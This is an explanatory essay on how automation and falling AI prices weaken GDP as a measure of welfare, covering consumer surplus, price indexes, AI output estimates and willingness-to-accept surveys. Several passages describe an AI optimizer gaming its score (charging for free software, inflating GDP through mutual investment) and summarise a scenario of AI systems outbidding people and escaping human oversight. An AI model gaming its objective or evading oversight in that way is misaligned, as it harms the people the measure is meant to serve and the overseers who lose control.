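# Measuring human welfare when automation drives prices toward zero

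## Why prices usually track value, and how automation weakens the link

Welfare means how well people's lives go, whatever theory of a good life one uses. Governments cannot observe it directly, so they have mostly relied on prices. Statisticians add up what people spend on goods and services and correct for inflation, and politicians treat growth in the total as a rough sign that people are better off. Economists have argued over the faults of this method since the 1930s, and automation makes one of them much larger. If machines, and AI systems in particular, push the prices of many goods toward zero, people may value those goods as much as ever, but a price-based total will cover less of what matters to them.

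The main total of this kind is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a period. Statisticians count only final goods and services so that they don't count flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again as part of the loaf. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes GDP both at current prices ("nominal" GDP) and adjusted for inflation ("real" GDP). The adjustment requires a price index, which measures the average change in prices and is used to convert spending into "real" quantities. If spending on bread doubles and the price of bread also doubles, the quantity of bread bought is unchanged. The consumer price index, published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), tracks the prices that urban consumers pay for a basket of goods of constant quality.

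### What one can learn from a price

In a competitive market, where no single buyer or seller can set the price, people keep buying a good until one more unit would be worth less to them than it costs. The price therefore equals the value of the last unit bought, which economists call marginal value. Marginal value can be far below the value of earlier units. For example, a household would pay nearly anything for its first litre of water in a day but pays very little for its last. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid for a good and what the buyer did pay, and sales records don't include it.

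A small example shows how much spending and value can differ. Suppose a town's demand for translated documents is P = 10 − Q/10, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of documents a day. The most valuable translation is worth almost $10 to the document's owner, and each one after it is worth ten cents less. Translators charge $6, so owners have 40 documents translated, since the fortieth translation is worth exactly $6, and they spend $240. Their surplus is the triangle between the demand line and the price, ½ × 40 × (10 − 6) = $80. The translations are worth $320 in total, and spending is three quarters of that.

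Then software does the same job for free. People now translate all 100 documents that have any value to them. Spending is zero, and the surplus is the whole triangle under the demand line, ½ × 100 × 10 = $500. The table also includes a price of $5, which matters later.

| Price | Documents | Recorded spending | Consumer surplus | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 40 | $240 | $80 | $320 |
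| $5 | 50 | $250 | $125 | $375 |
| $0 | 100 | $0 | $500 | $500 |

Recorded spending falls to zero while total value rises by more than half. Of the buyers' $420 gain, $240 is money they used to spend on translations, and $180 comes from sixty documents that nobody had bothered to translate at the old price. Brynjolfsson (2025) draws the same diagram in *GDP-B*, a talk on a proposed companion to GDP that adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods, and points out that the money buyers save, here $240, is a loss to the sellers. If that money paid for the time of translators who now do other useful work, society has saved real resources. If they find no other work, much of the buyers' gain is income the translators have lost. Buyers still have their $240 and will probably spend it on something, so GDP as a whole need not fall even though the translations drop out of the accounts.

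GDP worked as a guide to welfare because prices are good weights for small changes. At a price of $6, one more document adds about $6 to total value, and statisticians working at constant prices also add $6 to output. As long as prices move slowly and most goods have a price, the sum of many such changes follows people's gains fairly well. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Q&A* (2025), the economist Avinash Collis explains that when people consumed physical goods, more consumption raised both GDP and benefit, so the two were mostly correlated. But a good with a price of zero has a weight of zero, however many people use it. Collis adds that the information technology sector has stayed at around 4 to 5 percent of the US economy for forty years, even as computers spread into nearly everything.

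The people who build national accounts warn against treating them as direct measures of welfare. Simon Kuznets, who developed the early US national income figures, warned in 1934 that one could "scarcely" infer a nation's welfare from its national income. In its draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the shared rulebook for national statisticians, the United Nations says that compilers routinely advise against treating GDP as a direct measure of well-being, and acknowledges that people do so anyway.

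The misreading does more harm when someone acts on it. An optimizer is any agent, such as an AI system, firm or ministry, that chooses actions for their effect on a given score. Suppose the town puts an optimizer in charge of the translation price and scores it on recorded spending. It will choose $5, where spending peaks at $250. If the town started at $6, total value also rises, from $320 to $375. But if the town already had the free software, the optimizer would introduce a charge, which would raise spending from $0 to $250 and reduce total value by $125. Raising an indicator without raising the thing it stands for is called gaming. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once it is used as a target. In this town, spending and value rise together as the price falls from $10 to $5, but below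 $5 spending falls while value keeps rising. Someone who had only seen prices above $5 would therefore have had good evidence that spending was a sound measure.

### How automation parts price from value

Some goods become nearly free, as photography did before AI had anything to do with it. By Brynjolfsson's figures, people took 80 billion photographs in 2000, at about 50 cents each, and 1.6 trillion in 2021, at no cost per picture. Spending on film and developing fell sharply, and sales of digital cameras dropped from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023 as phones replaced them. People took twenty times as many pictures, yet photography's contribution to GDP shrank. Something similar is already happening with written work, though how far the effect will eventually reach is a forecast. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares about 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard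 paid plan in May 2025 with an estimated 400 million weekly users. Nearly all the others were using a free version, which statisticians do not explicitly record as household consumption.

Other goods did not exist before, so statisticians have no earlier price to compare. Before a product is invented, its price is in effect the level at which nobody would buy it ($10 in the example), and the whole area under the demand line is new when it arrives. If translation had been a new service entering at $6, the accounts would have recorded the $240 and missed the $80. If it had entered free, they would have missed all $500. Brynjolfsson's main case is the smartphone, which is complicated because it is a new good but also replaces the camera, alarm clock, music player and landline that its owner no longer buys. Unlike new goods that already exist, the products that automated research may bring are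 only a forecast, and nobody can yet say what people would pay for them.

Tasks also move out of the market and into the home. BEA's *GDP Education* (2020) lists parents' care for their own children and volunteers' work for charities among the things US GDP omits. When a family does for itself what it used to buy, the fee disappears from GDP but the service continues. Riley (2025), in *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth*, gives the example of travel, which people now plan and book online instead of through a travel agent. She also cites preliminary British research that valued the digital leisure services households produce for themselves, with social media as an input, at 8 percent of nominal GDP. The shift is already happening, but its size is uncertain, and it can raise or lower welfare. A person who drafts a contract with a chatbot saves a lawyer's fee but may lose an evening,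 and without data on how people use their time, nobody can tell whether the saving outweighs the loss. The United Nations draft leaves unpaid household services to complementary accounts that compilers can present alongside the main ones. It is still only a forecast that robots that clean and cook would move much more work from the market into the home.

Prices also depend on how much money people have, because a demand curve ranks wants by what people can pay. If a translation costs $6, a rich collector who values a translated wine catalogue at $9 will get it, while a poor patient who can find only $2 will not get her hospital letter translated. Such cases have been limited because most adults can sell their labour. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that if AI systems perform a large share of both mental and physical work, wages will no longer reliably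 give people a claim on what the economy produces. Prices would then increasingly reflect the wants of those who own machines, land and shares. This is mostly a forecast. Ruan's survey of the research includes a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found rapid adoption of chatbots with small effects on earnings and hours, and models by Korinek and Suh in which wages may rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to general AI. *GAGI* (2026), which proposes adjusting GDP per head downward for inequality, reports that productivity and wages diverged across the G7 economies from 2010 to 2026. Most of those years came before chatbots were in wide use, so AI can account for only part of the divergence. A later section covers the dispute over how to weight a poor person's dollar against a rich person's.

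Finally, sellers may shape the demand line itself, which everything above took as given. If the software firm runs a campaign, or tunes its recommendations, until people feel they need more translations, the line might become P = 12 − Q/10. At a price of zero they now translate 120 documents, and measured surplus rises from $500 to $720, though the software hasn't changed. The gain is genuine if the firm told people about uses they had overlooked, but the demand curve would look the same if it had instead made them anxious about unread mail. Advertising has always had some of this power, and recommendation systems have it now. Ruan worries about AI systems that become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create, but her case is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of present demand is of this kind. The best evidence so far comes from experiments on social media, discussed in a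 separate section below.

### How fast AI itself is getting cheaper

How soon any of this matters depends partly on the price of AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate that the research group Epoch AI published in September 2026. According to the estimate, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance, here in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess) falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a new OpenAI model could answer 75 percent of the questions on a hard science exam at an average of 30 cents per question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent per question. The cost falls fastest just after a level of performance becomes available, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to under 5-fold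 a year two years later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report, compares the fall in AI prices with those of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing, none of which ever got cheaper so quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

These prices apply to a buyer who needs a fixed level of ability and switches to whichever model offers it most cheaply. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted list prices to build something closer to an official price index. After adjusting for capability, the price per token (the small unit of text by which providers charge) fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with more than 90 percent a year on Epoch AI's measure. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so customers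 were getting more ability for about the same money. For anyone who always buys the best model, this is more relevant than the falling price of a fixed level of ability.

Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, which is the price a household or firm cares about. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's figure, because the data cover only 14 of the 87 models on the relevant cost frontier. It is also unclear what a falling price means when investors are covering the losses of the firms that charge it. Nils Lehr, commenting on Epoch AI's summary, guessed that the curve would be much flatter if it included those losses.

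In Zhu's work, six of the nine benchmarks that one of the tests could check showed signs consistent with contamination, meaning that the questions may have leaked into the models' training text, which can happen without anyone cheating. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of the three statistical treatments it lowered the estimated rate of price decline by roughly half or more. A corrupted score can rank things correctly while badly misstating the size of the differences between them. This matters for every measure in the sections to come, because weighing welfare gains against losses requires getting the size of those differences right.

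### What will keep a price

Not all prices are heading for zero, because a price is a rate of exchange. If translations become free and land does not, land becomes more expensive relative to everything else people could buy with the same money. Ruan lists what could stay scarce even with very capable AI: energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure, human attention, care, trusted institutions, and "positional" goods, which people value because others lack them.

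Energy is the clearest case, because automation uses so much of it. Coyle and Poquiz cite forecasts that the power demand of US data centres will grow by 7 to 18 percent a year to 2030. Computing hardware could also become more expensive. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that as AI systems learn to do what top human workers do, demand for chips will raise their price, perhaps tenfold or more, making them too expensive for trivial uses such as generated video clips. Patel expects this to last until robots build the chips and bring the price back down toward the cost of raw materials. His forecast depends on many assumptions, but it gives a reason to doubt that more capable machines will make everything cheaper.

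Status goods raise the reverse of the problem in the translation case, where value grew and spending vanished. A town has only so many houses with the best view. If automation makes all the residents richer, they will bid more for those houses, but the same number of families will live in them. A careful price index will remove most of this increase from real GDP, but current-dollar spending will still show growth where nobody's position has improved.

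Human attention is scarce because a day has only 24 hours. Many "free" services take attention instead of money from users and sell it to advertisers, so some money does appear in the accounts, but it is a poor guide to how much users benefit. Brynjolfsson notes that advertising revenue is generally not proportional to consumer surplus. There is no reason it should be, since advertisers pay for the chance of a sale and care about users' enjoyment only as a way to get their attention.

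A heavily automated economy may therefore have a large GDP that consists mostly of rent, power, chips, personal care and prestige, and excludes much of what people use every day. This would affect governments first. According to BEA, the White House and Congress use GDP figures to plan spending and taxes, and the Federal Reserve uses them when setting monetary policy. AI systems are the other user of such measures. If people hand over decisions about budgets, prices or services to software agents, they have to tell those agents what counts as a good result. An agent that searches thousands of options for the highest score is far more likely than a ministry to find the option equivalent to charging $5 for free software.

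The proposed alternatives differ in how far they depart from GDP. Some economists would keep GDP but correct it for quality and new goods. Others would ask people how much money they would accept to give up a good, or infer the value of staying alive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Another group would stop using money as the unit and ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Others in this group would record what people are able to do and be, or how they spend their time and how they feel during it. Some AI researchers have proposed that AI systems aim to increase human power itself.

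## Keeping GDP and correcting it for quality and new goods

The most cautious response to falling prices is to keep GDP and correct the price indexes behind it. Supporters of this approach usually admit that GDP leaves a lot out, but they argue that it is based mostly on recorded transactions, that countries calculate it by shared rules, and that the alternatives would require statisticians to estimate things that sales data don't show.

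### What the national accounts have going for them

Statisticians can check GDP by calculating it in more than one way, while a survey of how satisfied people feel has no comparable check. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a BEA staff paper, gives an example in which a telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for a customer service application with AI in it. Statisticians can record the $100 as investment by the buyer. They can also add up the value each producer contributed, $80 at the software firm and $20 at the firms that supplied its rent, electricity and repairs. Or they can add up the incomes the work generated, $60 in pay and $40 in operating surplus (roughly, profit before depreciation). All three methods give $100. In practice the totals never match exactly, but they draw on partly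 different surveys, tax records and audited company accounts, so a large error in one tends to create a visible gap between them.

GDP per head also correlates with many things people care about more than GDP. The Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free markets, points out that people in countries with a higher real GDP per head tend to live longer, lose fewer infants, spend more years in school and report higher life satisfaction. A study of European regions between 2008 and 2019 also linked higher GDP per head to longer lives. Healthy and educated people produce more, so some of the causation probably runs from welfare to GDP. More importantly here, all this evidence comes from economies where most adults could sell their labour and most goods had a price, so it is a weak guide to what happens when either condition fails.

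Some defenders of GDP think it shouldn't be judged by how well it tracks welfare, because national accountants built it to measure production. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a chatbot that sorts medical cases by urgency as well as staff did. Recorded output may fall even though patients do no worse, which Coyle and Poquiz regard as a known limitation of GDP as a guide to welfare. If GDP is judged as a measure of production, the statisticians have made no mistake, because the economy did produce fewer paid hours of sorting.

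### How statisticians adjust for quality

Even when statisticians only want to measure production, they have to separate price increases from quality improvements. Hedonic adjustment does this by treating a product as a bundle of characteristics, each with its own price. Suppose last year's standard laptop cost $1,000, and this year's costs the same but has twice the memory. Statisticians collect the prices and specifications of many laptops and use regression to estimate how much more buyers pay for the extra memory when everything else is the same. If they estimate $150, this year's laptop would have cost $850 with last year's memory, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 15 percent. If total spending on laptops hasn't changed, real purchases have risen by about 18 percent, since 1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18. When an identical model is on sale in both years, statisticians can instead use the matched-model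 method, which compares its two prices directly.

The effects add up over time. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the US consumer price index for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. The index shows how much cheaper a computer with 2005 characteristics had become. Hardly anyone in 2018 would have wanted such a computer, and few people paid three quarters less for the one they bought.

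The $150 in the laptop example is a market price, the amount that buyers at the margin pay for more memory. Hedonic adjustment therefore leaves out consumer surplus, just as ordinary prices do. It also can't add a free product's value to real GDP, because zero spending divided by any price index is zero.

### How they add up goods whose prices move apart

After adjusting each product for quality, statisticians combine the growth rates of thousands of products into one by chain-weighting. They weight each product's growth by its share of spending, recalculate the shares each year, and multiply the yearly results together. If they kept using one year's weights, a product whose price had since collapsed would still count as if it were expensive.

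Each link in the chain still covers two years with different prices, so BEA calculates growth once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, then takes the geometric average (the square root of the product of the two growth factors). The choice of prices hardly matters for most products, but it can matter enormously for one as volatile as AI. The table assumes that AI services take 1 percent of final spending in both years and that nothing else in the economy changes. It shows the growth of the whole economy for two rates of decline in the price of AI, which are close to Zhu's and Epoch AI's rival estimates in the previous section.

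| Fall in the price of AI | Growth at earlier prices | Growth at later prices | Chain-weighted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

When the price of AI falls by 90 percent, people get ten times as much of it for the same money. The extra AI looks like a huge addition to output when valued at the earlier prices, but it is almost worthless at the later ones. Even if AI is only one percent of spending and nothing else changes, the economy appears to stagnate or boom depending on how statisticians measure AI's price.

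### A GDP for the AI sector

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey treat the US AI industry as a small economy of its own. They estimate its "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, which is under 1 percent of US GDP at current prices. Adjusted for quality, they estimate that AI GDP is growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year.

Korinek and McKelvey's working paper, *Measuring the AI economy* (2026), attributes the growth in AI output to larger data centres, more efficient chips and better algorithms, whose effects multiply together. US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by more than 200 percent because each dollar bought more powerful chips. Quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000 percent. They based the quality adjustment on the prices developers pay for a fixed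 level of performance and on the pace of algorithmic progress.

The yearly figures that Jack Clark quotes in Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* can be used to split output growth in 2025 roughly into spending, chips and algorithms. Spending rose from $90 billion to $219 billion, a factor of 2.4. Capacity at least tripled, so better chips contributed a factor of at least 1.2. Output rose by 2,271 percent, or nearly 24-fold, which leaves a factor of up to 8 for algorithms. Algorithms are therefore the largest part of the estimate and the hardest to verify, since nobody can count them like chips. Some of that factor could be thinner profit margins, because the calculation used providers' prices.

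The same figures show why conventional statistics capture so little of this. If spending rises 2.4-fold and output 24-fold, the price of a unit of output has fallen by about 90 percent. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI with semiconductors, which stayed a modest share of GDP for decades as their performance soared. They worry that a finance ministry using conventional data will underestimate the chance that AI reduces its revenue from wage taxes, and they want governments to start separate AI accounts now. Korinek has since joined the AI company Anthropic, though he did most of the work before that. One reader of Clark's newsletter objected that GDP is a trailing indicator, meant to show whether a transformation has happened. That seems right, but it is a weak argument against collecting the other figures too.

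A 24-fold rise in AI output is a poor measure of the gain in welfare. Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some level and much less after it. In the town from the previous section, free software already translates all 100 documents that anyone wants translated. If the software becomes 24 times as capable, quality-adjusted capacity rises 24-fold, but the residents gain nothing until they find a new use for it. The Cato Institute cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 73 trillion between 1850 and 2006. Computers changed people's lives, but they didn't raise welfare by anything close to that factor.

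### What the official rules leave open

The 2025 System of National Accounts classifies AI as a distinct type of software and recommends recording data as an asset. According to Coyle and Poquiz, the new rules do not settle how to value AI assets, what price index to apply to them, or how fast to write them off. The rules value a data set by the cost of producing it plus, for commercial producers, a mark-up for expected profit. But the value of training data depends on how good the resulting models turn out to be.

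Valuing output by its cost works even less well when the cost approaches zero. A firm that uses a song in its advertising for several years should record the song as an investment, at its production cost or market price. If a model writes the song for almost nothing, the production cost doesn't indicate its value, and Coyle and Poquiz ask what would count as a unit of song. Statisticians also often value public services by what governments spend on them, so a welfare office that uses AI to reach the same decisions with fewer staff may appear to produce less. Hedonic methods won't easily solve these problems, since they suit products like cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable, better than services that keep changing and may be priced differently for each customer.

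A more practical difficulty is that no product category in BEA's accounts is solely AI, Highfill and colleagues report, although the accounts distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws. They propose a satellite account, a supplementary set of statistics that applies GDP's methods to one part of the economy. Its compilers would first decide what counts as AI, then estimate the AI share of each broader category, often from data bought from private firms, and trace the resulting output and jobs through the accounts. Arora (2026), BEA's director, announced in June that the agency would publish experimental figures during the year, covering activities such as data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. In late November BEA still listed the figures as planned. It now called their subject the "SI economy", because a September executive order had replaced "artificial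 intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch.

International trade also makes it harder to measure how much AI a country produces. GDP covers only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that spending on the AI buildout contributed about 0.75 percentage points to US growth in late 2025 before subtracting imports, and 0.14 after. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* argues that official figures understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year because they miss most of the value that American firms create when they design chips that others make and sell abroad. Resolving both issues would improve estimates of production but would not measure what AI is worth to the people who use it.

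### Food and string quartets

A deeper objection applies even when the data are perfect. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, start with an economy that produces only food, where productivity and real GDP both rise 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, where productivity rises only 1 percent a year. Any single product can do a person only so much good (an infinite supply of apples would not make anyone infinitely happy), so as food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their income on quartets.

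Chain-weighted growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending. When food takes 90 percent of spending, growth is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 percent. When food has fallen to 20 percent, growth is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 percent, and it keeps falling toward 1 percent. If nobody had invented the quartet, growth would have stayed at 5 percent. Over fifty years, an economy growing at 5 percent expands more than 11-fold, while one growing at 1.8 percent expands about 2.4-fold. Yet people are better off with quartets, since they could have kept buying only food and chose not to. Without quartets, people can buy only food, so statisticians keep giving full weight to extra food that barely improves anyone's life.

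The problem arises because wants change as people get richer. Price indexes work best when preferences are "homothetic", meaning that someone who prefers one basket of goods to another would still prefer it if both baskets were a thousand times larger. But a hungry person who prefers one good meal to a crumb and a few bars of Haydn would prefer the basket with music if both baskets were made large enough.

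Correcting GDP for the arrival of the new good would help only temporarily. A statistician could estimate what the first quartets were worth beyond their price and add that to real GDP in the year of the invention. This raises growth only in that year, and the economy with quartets grows more slowly in every later year, so the economy without them eventually has the higher real GDP.

Trammell and Jones also reject the defence that GDP only measures production, arguing that a world with infinitely more GDP need not be a better one. In their example, loaves and concerts have no common physical unit, so statisticians have to add them up using prices. Prices depend on what people want, so a figure for total production already contains a judgement about value.

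The example compares two imagined economies, and within each, GDP and welfare rise together every year, so it gives no reason to think that a country whose real GDP is growing is getting worse off. But it does give a reason not to read a growth rate as the speed at which lives are improving. Automation will probably make that reading more misleading, because the work that machines do cheaply will resemble food and whatever they can't do will resemble quartets. Trammell and Jones would instead infer welfare from what people pay to avoid a risk of death, a method covered in a later section.

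### How to raise GDP without helping anyone

An optimizer scored on real GDP fifty years from now would have a reason to prevent the invention of the string quartet, and it would also have cruder ways to raise its score.

The easiest is to put a price on the unpaid work that GDP omits. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) repeats the old example of the man who marries his maid, which lowers GDP because her work is no longer paid. The reverse happens if two parents who each look after their own toddler are instead each paid $30,000 a year to look after the other's. GDP rises by $60,000, while the children get the same hours of care from someone who knows them less well. Some moves from unpaid to paid care help, for instance when they free a parent for work she prefers, but GDP rises either way.

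GDP accounting avoids the simplest kind of double counting when machines trade with each other. In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a software company pays $25 to use an AI code generator and sells the resulting program to a client for $100. GDP rises by $100, not $125, because statisticians treat the $25 as an intermediate input. Two AI firms that buy each other's services as inputs therefore add to GDP only what they eventually sell to a final buyer, however much they trade with each other.

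Investment is a way around this. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of software, chips or a data centre as final, along with software and research that a firm produces for its own use. In another of the BEA examples, a company develops $100 worth of AI research and software in-house, and GDP rises by $100 although nobody has bought anything. This is normally sensible, since firms invest to sell something to people later. But a group of automated firms could keep building data centres and writing software for one another, and GDP would keep growing whether or not any household ever used the result. GDP is also "gross", meaning that statisticians do not subtract the wear and obsolescence of this equipment. Net domestic product does subtract it, and would remove part of the incentive.

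The last option is to make generous adjustments for quality. As the earlier table shows, raising the estimated fall in AI prices from 40 to 90 percent can add more than four percentage points to a country's growth. An agency under political pressure could choose the more flattering index without inventing any sales. The Cato Institute concedes that authoritarian governments have a strong incentive to fudge their GDP. With laptops, the market limits how far quality can be overstated to some extent, because if buyers don't care about extra memory, they won't pay more for it and the regression will give it little value. But when statisticians measure quality by benchmark scores, a developer can raise measured real output by training its models to pass the test.

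### Growth that no longer serves people

GDP could stop tracking welfare even if nobody tries to game it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies have served people reasonably well because they needed people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. People can buy coffee mainly because they are paid for useful work. If AI systems do that work instead, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

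Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain well off in absolute terms, through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. GDP grows quickly while becoming "increasingly disconnected from human needs and preferences", until most activity consists of building and running computers for purposes that matter to no human. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich and entertainment might be nearly free. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and don't estimate how likely either outcome is or when it might arrive.

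*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) places *Gradual Disempowerment* among several scenarios that assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. If progress stalls while human labour is still needed, people will continue to earn and spend wages. Another objection is based on how GDP is counted. All income in GDP goes to someone, and at present the profits of automated firms belong to people, directly or through funds and governments, and those people can spend them on what they want. For the economy to stop serving people altogether, the owners would have to lose control of what they own. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen, since AI systems may work too fast for anyone to oversee and some may effectively own themselves. But the objection shifts the dispute from production to ownership and control, where governments have more time and more tools than the bleakest version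 of the scenario suggests.

Governments would also have some warning, because statisticians already publish household consumption and labour's share of income separately from total GDP, and BEA publishes estimates of how personal income divides among households. Labour's share may be less steady than the scenario assumes at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call it remarkably stable for over a century, while Coyle and Poquiz say it has fallen significantly since the 1950s and levelled off in recent decades. A fall in consumption's share of GDP would be harder to interpret, because people may be losing influence over the economy or may be getting for free what they used to buy.

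## Asking what people would need to be paid to give a good up

GDP-B is a companion to GDP that adds the surplus from new and free goods. It is meant to distinguish people who have become poorer from people who now get for free what they used to buy. Brynjolfsson developed it with Avinash Collis, Erwin Diewert, Felix Eggers and Kevin Fox, and they published the full method in 2025.

To value goods that have no price, they use willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they have. In their notation,

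m = c(u, p, 0) − c(u, p, z)

Here z stands for the free goods a household uses, p for the prices of the things it buys, and u for its present standard of living. The function c gives the least the household must spend to reach that standard, so m is the extra money it would need to live as well as it does now if the free goods disappeared. This amount can be large even when one more unit of the good is worth nothing. In the town with free translation software, translating a hundredth document is worth nothing to its owner, but residents would need $500 a day to do without translation.

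Some critics object that free services aren't free, because people give up data and attention to use them. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the payment people would need to leave a service already reflects these drawbacks, since someone who resents its advertising will ask for less.

The simplest version of GDP-B adds m to GDP and calculates growth from the total. In experiments in 2016 and 2017, the median American Facebook user needed $42.17 to give it up for a month, or about $506 a year. With 202 million users, this adds $102 billion to the 2017 GDP of $19.39 trillion. It adds nothing in 2003, before Facebook existed. Average real growth between 2003 and 2017 rises from 1.83 to 1.87 percent a year.

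A second version uses the reservation price, the price at which nobody would use the good, and puts growth at 1.91 percent. The result is sensitive to a few extreme answers. The GDP-B team estimated a reservation price of $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars after leaving out responses to the lowest and highest offers, $1 and $1,000. Including those responses raised the reservation price to $8,126 and growth to 2.20 percent.

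### One offer to each person

Economists could instead ask about willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to get the good, but this is awkward for free goods. *How much is social media worth?* reports auctions that paid people to quit Facebook. Participants already had free access, so they bid the compensation they would need to give it up. Some people also give very low answers in protest when asked to pay for something that has always been free. Income also limits how much people can pay, but it doesn't limit how much compensation they can refuse. Someone living on $1,500 a month may well turn down $2,000 to lose touch with her family, even though she couldn't pay that much to stay in touch.

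Asking what people would accept to give up a good (willingness to accept, or WTA) can produce a much larger value than asking what they would pay to keep it. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) estimated that in 2017 the median American internet user would have needed $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year. They also had people pick the best and worst items from lists that mixed lost services with lost income, a method whose results are closer to willingness to pay. By that method, losing all search engines for a year ranked as less bad than earning $1,000 less. The two methods put the goods in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.91, but their dollar values for search engines differ more than seventeenfold. Supporters of WTA argue that it is the right measure for goods people already have, because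 it values the loss they would suffer. That is reasonable, but a total based on WTA can be far larger than what people could or would pay.

To estimate willingness to accept (WTA), researchers ask each person whether they would give up the good for a month in return for a single amount, say $50. The amount is chosen at random for each person. Answering yes or no is easier than naming a price, and the share of people who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve.

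The researchers then fit a smooth curve to the answers. They usually use a logit, in which the probability that a person accepts an offer of p dollars is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Researchers choose α and β to match the answers as closely as possible. A larger β means that the share of users who accept rises faster as the offer grows. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, or e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share of users who refuse each offer. If the offer rises one dollar at a time and each refusal adds one dollar to a user's value, the average value across all users is the sum of the shares who refuse at each step. Researchers can't raise the offer forever, so they stop at a cap.

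### What Americans would need to be paid to give up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied this method to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. After cleaning the data, they had 1,491 answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

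| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last line multiplies the mean by the number of users and by twelve months, which gives 124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from higher valuations among the original number of users, about $20 billion from new users at the original valuation, and the remaining $5 billion from the rise in valuation applied to the new users. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracking page, *What is generative AI worth?*, the total reached $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July, so all of that growth came from additional users.

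The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users would demand hundreds of dollars to leave. A logit curve with the reported mean and median is very flat, with a β of about 0.41. On this curve, half of users would leave for $11.48 or less, but 29 percent would refuse $100, and the area under the curve beyond $100 accounts for about $86 of the $124.50 mean.

The $124.50 mean also depends partly on the choice to cap values at $500. In the survey, 12 percent of those offered $500 refused it. If the cap were $100 higher, each of them could add at most another $100, so the mean could rise by at most 0.12 × $100 = $12 a month, or about $17 billion a year across all users. (The fitted curve puts the share refusing at about 17.5 percent, which would make the limit $17.50.) Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative, which is true in the sense that a higher one could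 only raise the estimate. But whenever β is below 1, the area under this kind of logit curve grows without limit as the cap rises.

The GDP-B team used medians for Facebook so that extreme answers wouldn't dominate. Using the median for AI would give $11.48 × 115.33 million × 12, or about $16 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of the published total. The 2026 paper compares its $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025, and concludes that consumers capture most of the gains. With the median, the American surplus would be only slightly larger than that revenue.

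The mean is the right statistic for a total because large gains should count even if only a few people have them. But it gives the most weight to the answers that are hardest to trust. If 5 percent of respondents had clicked "no" to everything without thinking, and the tools were worth nothing to them, their answers alone would have added $25 to the mean. The survey did include an attention check, which 99.7 percent of respondents passed.

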